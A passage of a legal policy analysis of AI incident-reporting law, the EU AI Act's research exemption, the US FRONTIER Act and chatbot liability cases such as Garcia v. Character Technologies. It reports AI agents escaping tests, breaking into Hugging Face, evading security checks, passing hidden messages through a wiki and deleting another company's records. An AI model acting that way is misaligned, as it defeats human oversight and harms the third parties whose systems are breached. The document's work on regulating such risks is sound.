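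The objection about delay depends on what the law requires. Reporting a break-in takes little time compared with the delay the break-in caused OpenAI, which describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work that followed. A duty to isolate and monitor every experiment would be much more expensive. It would make little sense for a small model with no tools, but more for one that can break into a well-defended company.

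A more serious worry is that fines would lead companies to stop looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and no victim had complained. If finding an incident had meant a large fine, its lawyers might have advised against the search. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself, and by requiring developers to keep and review records of dangerous tests.

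### Whether the EU AI Act covers the tests

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. According to Recital 25, which explains the exemptions, the Act should support innovation and should not undermine research.

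Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On this view, OpenAI was testing a model it had not put on the market, and an agent that escapes from a test has not entered service. The European Commission appears to agree, stating on its website that research and development before release is not subject to the Act.

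The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development, and on the guidelines, under which the model's life cycle starts at pretraining. The Commission repeated this position in September when Soares asked about the incidents.

This argument works better against Anthropic than against OpenAI. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were products, so the Commission can treat tests of them as part of a product's life cycle. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the Commission may have its weakest legal claim over the most serious break-in. It might still have authority over that model if OpenAI built it from the same pretrained model as a product. Its claim over GPT-5.6 Sol would be stronger if that model was already on the EU market.

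Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers another way to bring internal models under the Act. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market when a developer puts it into such a system. An American company might therefore be covered if it made the system's output available to its staff in Europe.

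Pistillo also reads the scientific exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU rules on chemicals. Under those rules, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can take place in a full-scale factory. Training a large model to improve a company's next product looks more like product-oriented research. But Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) arguably exempts testing before internal use begins. On this reading, the AI Act would apply to a model that writes its developer's software, but probably not to one that the developer is only training and testing.

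An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different theory, comparing such an incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Under this theory, the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The Act's text offers little support for this, though it is attractive as policy. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and a model that breaks into their servers has not been supplied to them. The theory would also start the developer's duties too late, because a duty to prevent an escape has to apply before the escape.

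The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and these agents did end up in such conditions. However, legislators seem to have had deliberate trials in mind, and neither company meant to run one. Scannell's reading is stronger for OpenAI's research model. EU legislators could settle the matter by stating that the Act covers powerful models when they are used internally or tested with tools, as California did for internal use in SB 53.

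Other laws may help the victims, but they also have gaps. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A developer whose agent escaped could readily use that defence, unless courts also ask what the developer did to prevent the escape. In California, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

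### The Commission's inquiries

By mid-October, the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Officials wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether any organisations in the EU were affected. On October 9, the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control.

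Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The Commission responded that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission makes that argument, it will have to defend its view of the research exemption, possibly before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

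### Which incidents a developer must report

A reporting law that covers internal models may still define an incident too narrowly. SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and none of the disclosed incidents caused either. OpenAI's agents did evade automated security checks, so a lawyer could argue that the hack falls under the law's separate category for models that deceive their developers. But even Senator Wiener accepts that SB 53 did not cover it.

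The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would improve on SB 53 only if it counted loss of control even when no one was injured. The table compares SB 53 with a definition that does this.

| Incident | SB 53 | Loss of control, no injury required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | No | Probably |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No | Open to dispute |
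| Google's Gemini at three companies | No | Open to dispute |

In the spring, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this only on September 5. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI reported the case to the EU, though the Commission would not say when. The case does not fit neatly into the EU Code's categories, which include security breaches and serious harm. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

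In the Anthropic and Google cases, a developer could argue that it never lost control. Anthropic points out that its models kept working on the exercises it had set them, and Google said that its model treated the credentials it guessed as within the scope of the test. Even so, Claude deleted a company's records. A better definition of loss of control would also count any unauthorised access to somebody else's systems, whatever the model's aim.

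Dropping the injury requirement would matter most for early warnings. In late May, OpenAI's team saw agents reaching the internet. If that had counted as a loss of control, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it within 15 days, by about mid-June, almost a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

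## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals: duties that grow with the size of the developer

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, six members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers to report incidents like this break-in to the federal government within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and points out that developers currently face no federal oversight requirement.

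The FRONTIER Act takes its compute threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53. Like SB 53, it gives larger developers more duties, but it adds a third tier for the largest, who face the closest scrutiny. It also lets the government halt a model, even during training. States would lose much of their power to make their own rules on the same subjects.

### What each tier owes

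The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any *frontier developer*, a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is *large* if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. It is *very large* if they had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

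| Duty | When | Frontier | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register with the regulator | Before developing, releasing or operating a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Throughout, with a yearly review | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Every three months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report on the model | By the day of release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
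| Report critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an auditor to check compliance with the framework | Every year | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether safety is adequate | At least every six months | No | No | Yes |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and receive the reports.

Registration is closer to New York's disclosure statement than to a licence to train. The developer lists its owners, offices and contacts and pays a fee, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a complete statement. A newcomer has 90 days to register after it first qualifies as large. A company becomes a frontier developer only when it starts a large training run, so it could be three months into that run before it had to register.

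The framework covers much the same topics as the one California requires, including how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The important difference is that the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. This could prevent companies from setting themselves weak standards, which is the main problem with SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that frameworks must conform to these minimums. But the section of the bill that requires a framework does not mention them, and the bill's penalties apply only to breaches of that section. A developer could exploit this gap, which Congress could close with one sentence.

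The FRONTIER Act's rule on internal use also improves slightly on California's, which covers only "any assessment" that a company makes. The Act requires a summary of "an assessment", which seems to mean that the developer has to make one. The developer also needs the Under Secretary's agreement to report less often than every three months.

At release, the developer must report the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them, and the results of any risk assessments made under its framework. It must file a new report for a substantial modification, which can include publishing the weights. A company that first sold access to a model and later published its weights would therefore probably report twice.

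The bill counts theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model as critical safety incidents even if no one is injured. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the incidents at Anthropic and Google would count.

Under the bill, incident reports are confidential, and the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress and the President would contain only anonymous, aggregated information. Most details of the OpenAI incident could therefore have stayed private, although Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said it was the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office. The bill also has no specific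 rule on isolating test environments. Another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add one after the hack, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

The maximum penalty for most breaches is $1 million, the same as in SB 53, but each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million.

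### Three companies

Consider three companies, each of which has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. All the figures cover the previous 36 months.

A start-up with revenue of $20 million is in the lowest tier however much it has spent. It must publish a report when it releases its model and tell the government about critical incidents. It is not required to have a framework, and the report only has to include risk assessments made under one, so the report may contain no risk assessments. This is very little oversight for a start-up that has $3 billion from investors to spend on training.

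Under the federal bill, a company with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending counts as large, so it must register, publish and follow a framework, summarise its internal risks and hire an auditor every year. California's SB 53 would not treat it as large, because its revenue is far below $500 million a year. The federal bill partly closes this gap for companies that spend heavily before they earn much.

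The last company has revenue of $2 billion and has spent $12 billion on AI. It meets the top tier's spending test but not its revenue test, so it counts only as large. It has the same duties as the $60 million company, though it has spent ten times as much. No licensed verifier would examine whether its safeguards were good enough.

King calls this a loophole and proposes counting a company as very large if it passes either test, which would put the $12 billion spender in the top tier. Spending alone might be a better test, because it is a better indicator of what a company can build. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford a verifier. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments", though the bill also uses a revenue test.

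A smaller flaw is that the definition of an affiliate covers companies that control each other "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct control. Under a literal reading, the revenue of a parent company that directly owned an AI developer would not count. This is probably a mistake, since the point of counting affiliates is to stop companies from splitting up to stay below a threshold.

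### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large AI companies instead of individual models. The incidents of 2026 support this approach. Several models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and the causes included a leaky test environment, missing monitoring and a decision by on-call staff to let a test continue. Examining any one model might have missed most of this. The company controls security, staffing and the handling of warnings, and a duty on the company covers all its models, including those it never releases.

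Companies are also easier to define. Training compute can understate what a model can do, while a company's spending is harder to disguise, and its accountants already record it. A $1 billion threshold also exempts university laboratories and small firms without anyone having to measure their training compute.

The weakness of tying duties to a developer's size is that a small company can also build a dangerous model. Size is a reasonable guide to who can train the most capable models from scratch, but a poor guide to who can fine-tune a published model for a harmful purpose or build a specialised model for designing viruses.

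The FRONTIER Act only partly shifts regulation from models to companies, because a company has no duties until it starts training a model above 10^26 FLOP. A developer could spend $12 billion on many models just below that threshold and face no requirements. King argues that the bill would be easy to adapt if models stopped being the right thing to regulate, since Congress could replace the few lines that depend on model size and keep the rest. But Congress has been slow to pass any law on frontier AI, so it would be safer to fix those lines now.

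### Who judges the largest developers

Under the bill, an auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, as in Illinois. For very large developers, a licensed verifier also checks whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. King compares the auditor to a professor who glances at an essay to see that it answers the question, and the verifier to one who judges whether the argument is sound.

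The Under Secretary would license verifiers after approving their methods and independence from the AI industry. A verifier has access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and its work covers internal use as well as release. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot have unwelcome findings removed first. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

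King traces this approach to "regulatory markets", an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023. The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them. King expects competition to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent.

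This argument is only half convincing, because developers want a fast and competent verifier but many would also like a lenient one, and under the bill they choose their own. The main safeguard is that a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. This safeguard works only if the Under Secretary has staff who can recognise bad verification. King therefore wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. An earlier draft of the legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but the FRONTIER Act does not mention it.

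The licence matters even more because the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the bill protects verifiers even when they are careless. It gives developers no such immunity.

The bill also does not directly require a developer to follow the verifier's recommendations. It lists fines for refusing access or failing to reply, but none for releasing a model that the verifier considers inadequately protected. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and these might add such a requirement. Otherwise, a developer that ignores the recommendations risks bad publicity, and a government order if the danger is imminent.

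Verification would not start soon either. The duty begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and licensed a verifier immediately afterwards, the first six-monthly report might arrive two years after the bill became law, and AI capabilities could change a great deal in that time.

### The power to stop a model

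The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power applies to developers in every tier, so the Secretary could use it against a start-up with $20 million of revenue. SB 53 gives California no such power.

The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. If the developer waits as long as it can to ask for a hearing, the timetable is:

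- day 0: the Secretary serves the order, and it takes effect;
- day 10: the developer's last chance to request a hearing;
- day 40: the Secretary must rule on the request;
- day 45: the order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order;
- day 135: a final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it.

A developer that asks for a hearing on day 1 must receive a ruling by day 31, and the provisional order lapses a week later at the latest. A final order requires written findings. It expires unless the Secretary renews it, and each renewal requires a new finding and extends the temporary ban by up to 90 days.

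No court may review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, a developer could lose up to 45 days without ever getting to challenge it in court on other grounds. Once there is a final order, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn it if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. Until then, the only hearing is before the Secretary who issued the order or an officer the Secretary has chosen, although the Secretary has to justify the order.

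This gives one official a lot of power, but if the government had to persuade a court first, a developer could publish a model's weights before the judge ruled, and no later ruling could recall them. A 45-day delay is expensive for a company whose rivals release new models every few months, but it is reversible. The bill also limits the government by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

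The definition of that risk needs more work. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. A model might present such a risk today even if no disaster was likely for years. Read this way, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could suspend many models. A court would probably require the harm itself to be close, but Congress should write that requirement into the bill.

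Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Orders and modified models

An emergency order also covers versions of the model that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, unless the order excludes them. It extends to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs, so a company could not escape an order by training a copy under a new name. This is stricter than the EU's approach to distillation.

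But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. If the Secretary suspends an open-weight model a week after its release, the developer must stop distributing it, but a stranger who has already downloaded the model and fine-tunes it independently is not bound. The power is therefore useful mainly before release for open-weight models.

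The bill also leaves unclear who becomes a developer by modifying a model. Its compute count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so someone who spends $50 fine-tuning a published frontier model might count as a frontier developer and owe the government incident reports. If only the modifier's own compute counted, as seems to be the case under SB 53, almost no modifier would have any duties. The EU's one-third rule is flawed, but a company can at least work out whether the rule covers it.

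### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

A verifier has to decide whether a very large developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, this means enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Some weighing of benefits against risks is sensible. Regulators approve medicines with serious side effects when the benefits are greater, and a rule against any catastrophic risk could prohibit models that speed up medical research. But the bill compares total benefits with total risk, and it would be more useful to compare the cost of a safeguard with the risk it removes.

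Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model will bring benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is

$$0.01 \times \$1{,}000 \text{ billion} = \$10 \text{ billion a year}.$$

The benefits are five times as large, so the model passes. Suppose a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the chance of catastrophe. It would prevent $5 billion a year in expected harm, fifty times its cost. A duty of reasonable care would almost certainly require the safeguard, but the bill's definition would not, because the model was acceptable without it.

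This definition would also let a developer impose more risk on the public as its model becomes more valuable. The company and its customers may get most of the benefits, while the victims of a pandemic or a cyberattack may get none. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order without applying this test, but only for imminent dangers.

Verifiers would struggle to do the calculation anyway. Even the industry's best risk analysis is weak, and the bill would also require an estimate of a model's benefits, which are at least as hard to predict. A verifier unsure of both figures could justify almost any conclusion. Congress could improve the definition by also requiring any safeguard whose cost is small compared with the risk it removes.

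### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary must review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, and may raise but not lower them. Allowing increases makes sense because the number of models above 10^26 FLOP is likely to keep growing, and some of them will probably be ordinary within a few years. Inflation will also push more companies over the financial thresholds.

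But better algorithms could make a lower compute threshold necessary. If a developer used only 8 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model trained with 2 × 10^26, the new model would be just as dangerous but would fall outside the bill. The developer would have no duties for it, and the Secretary could not use the emergency power against it, because that power covers only frontier models.

The bill is inconsistent about this. It requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk, and to consider improvements in algorithms, but it forbids the change that those improvements would most often justify.

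King supports the bill but wants the compute threshold to be adjustable both up and down. King also suggests covering any model that scores high enough on dangerous-capability benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce. The second proposal is better because it would tie coverage directly to how dangerous a model is. It would still miss a developer that did not run the tests, so the department would need some way to require them.

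### What states would lose

The argument over preemption began with an earlier discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and would have blocked a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, among other laws. The draft also dealt with cybersecurity, education, the workforce and research, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

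Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against its preemption clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act would restrict a narrower set of state laws. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, apply general laws such as those on negligence, and decide what their own agencies buy. The federal bill has no whistleblower protections, but California's would apparently survive.

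The narrower clause won over several critics. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written", called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 and now works for the advocacy group Encode, called it "meaningfully better". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, praised both the narrower preemption and the audit rules in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

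The new clause is broader in one respect, though, because the FRONTIER Act has no end date, while the June draft would have restrained the states for three years. If the federal rules turned out to be weak, or a later government declined to enforce them, states could not replace them without permission from Congress. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal rules if they opted in to receive the reports.

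The clause is also unclear about existing laws. It bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations". King takes this to mean new state laws, and California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new. But Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A court would have to decide, and until it did, developers would not know which incident deadlines applied to them.

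More seriously, the clause protects companies that the federal bill does not regulate. It bars states from requiring incident reports from any developer of an AI model, while the federal duty applies only above 10^26 FLOP. If someone stole a small, specialised model for designing viruses, its developer would not have to tell the federal government, and no state could pass a new law requiring a report. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it did not cover models like this one. Congress could solve the problem by limiting preemption to the developers that the federal bill regulates.

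For those developers, the exchange is mostly good. The federal bill has a better definition of an incident than SB 53, a shorter reporting deadline and much stronger outside scrutiny. A single national standard would simplify compliance less than the bill's sponsors suggest, because the three state laws are already so similar. The benefit would grow if more states passed conflicting laws.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took a stricter view in a letter to Senate leaders, which Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and many other organisations also signed (ARI, 2026). The signatories wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and they wanted the government rather than companies to set binding safety standards. The FRONTIER Act only partly meets the second demand. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks and approves verifiers'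 methods, but each company still writes its own safety plan.

### The rival proposals

*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes a general duty of care that senators were considering. Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the proposal. They were also discussing limits on state laws and a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model.

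A duty of care would avoid the FRONTIER Act's mistake of letting large benefits excuse a missing safeguard, and government auditors would not depend on developers for business. But nobody had settled what "reasonable" care meant, and the government would have to recruit experts whom AI companies can pay far more. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are partly a response to that hiring problem.

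Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a separate framework in October that also gives the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Another Democratic proposal would create an AI Safety Board and provide for 45 days of access to a model before its release. The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period, and a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model. The 45 days would be most useful for an open-weight model, because officials could find a problem while the developer could still withhold the weights.

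*Policy on the AI Exponential*, one of two proposals from Anthropic, was published in June. It would regulate models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The company spending $12 billion in the earlier example would be covered, because meeting either financial threshold is enough. Covered companies would need an independent evaluator and a strong security programme. The government could block or deter dangerous releases, with penalties that rise with a company's global revenue.

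Anthropic also argued in June that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as this framework. The FRONTIER Act arguably would not meet that condition, because its compute threshold is ten times higher, it requires licensed verification only for the largest developers, and its penalties do not depend on revenue. But the Act could also be used to stop development and internal use, while Anthropic's summary of its framework covers only blocking deployment.

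The company's second proposal seems weaker. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates criticised the bill, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Companies understandably want a judge to check the government's decision, but it is safer to do this after a short suspension, as in the FRONTIER Act.

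The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no duty that a court could enforce. ARI and its co-signatories object that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. Such an accord can still be useful for a company that intends to behave well, and it can take effect without waiting for Congress. It does little about a company that refuses to sign or later changes its mind.

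### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals is law as of early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced. The bill is still pending. Subramanyam had hoped that a committee would debate and amend it in September.

The Senate negotiations had stalled by the end of that month. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump might not sign a bill even if Congress passed it, because he said in September that existing powers were adequate. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added another set of principles for legislation.

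The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect that month, so developers will have three state laws to follow and no federal one unless Congress acts within weeks.

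## Garcia v. Character Technologies: answering for harm in court

While Congress debates what developers should have to do in advance, families have been suing them over deaths. The families rely on laws older than AI, and judges have to work out how those laws apply to a chatbot. The most informative ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. It allowed Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide, to sue both the company that ran a chatbot app and Google, which she said had supplied the underlying technology.

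The court was deciding whether to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim. The account below is therefore Garcia's and has not been tested at trial.

### The facts and the claims

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's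 model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He became deeply attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from other people and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with the character.

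Garcia's two most important claims were negligence and strict product liability. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care, so the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Under *strict liability*, the plaintiff must show only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

A product can have a *defective design* even if the factory made every copy exactly as intended. Courts usually ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. The second test makes strict liability similar to negligence, because both compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented.

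The court dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. On negligence, it found no authority for Garcia's argument that control over an app creates the kind of duty a hospital owes a patient in its custody. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to the public and who can control that risk. The court held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. It based this duty on knowledge and control, two of the usual grounds for imposing one. On the facts of this case, the duty began at release.

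### When a chatbot counts as a product

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, so product liability did not apply. US courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. In one case, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son, and the court held that any harm came from the game's expressive content. But a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product because the plaintiff's claim, that the app had distracted a driver, was about how the app worked.

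The judge in Garcia's case made the same distinction, treating the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from its design rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia complained about what the characters said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

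The line between design and expression is clear for an age check but much less clear for mannerisms, because a character that stutters or insists it is human does so in words. Almost any complaint about a language model's behaviour could be described as being about either its design or its expression. If later courts treat these complaints as being about expression, product liability will cover age checks and parental controls but not the training that shaped how the model talks, and only the developer controls that training.

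The defendants also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The judge accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model should count as expression.

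### Why Google could be sued

Google neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, however, the maker of a component can be liable for a finished product if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into the product in a way that made the product defective.

Garcia alleged that engineers had invented and first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. The court found these allegations enough to let the claim proceed. It contrasted Google with a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. Another court had held that this joint design work was not substantial participation.

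The judge also let Garcia pursue her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. The claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to Google's own research on the dangers of its models. This gives companies a reason not to study dangers, because their research can be used as evidence of what they knew. Negligence law partly corrects this, since a company can be negligent about a danger it *should* have known about.

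Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. It told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia's lawyer called the decision historic.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle before a court decided who was right. The court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement covered Character Technologies, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026).

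### What the ruling means for other developers

The ruling does not bind other courts, and the court did not decide whether the app was defective or whether Google supplied a component. Google's position was also unusual, because few developers have such close ties to the companies that build on their models. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how the technology was developed inside Google, spun out, and then partly brought back.

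Suppose instead that a developer sells a start-up access to a standard model, and the start-up builds a companion app for teenagers. The developer has arguably supplied a component and could be liable if the model itself was defective, for example because it encouraged self-harm regardless of the start-up's instructions. If the model was not defective and the start-up had left out an age check, the developer's case would be much stronger, unless it had helped design the app.

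It is less clear whether open-weight models count as components. The judge said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But a company that downloads published weights uses the developer's actual model rather than similar technology, so a court could still treat the weights as a component.

### Raine v. OpenAI

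In the next important case, OpenAI both developed the model and ran the product, so the question of suppliers does not arise. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and gave him instructions, according to a summary of their complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

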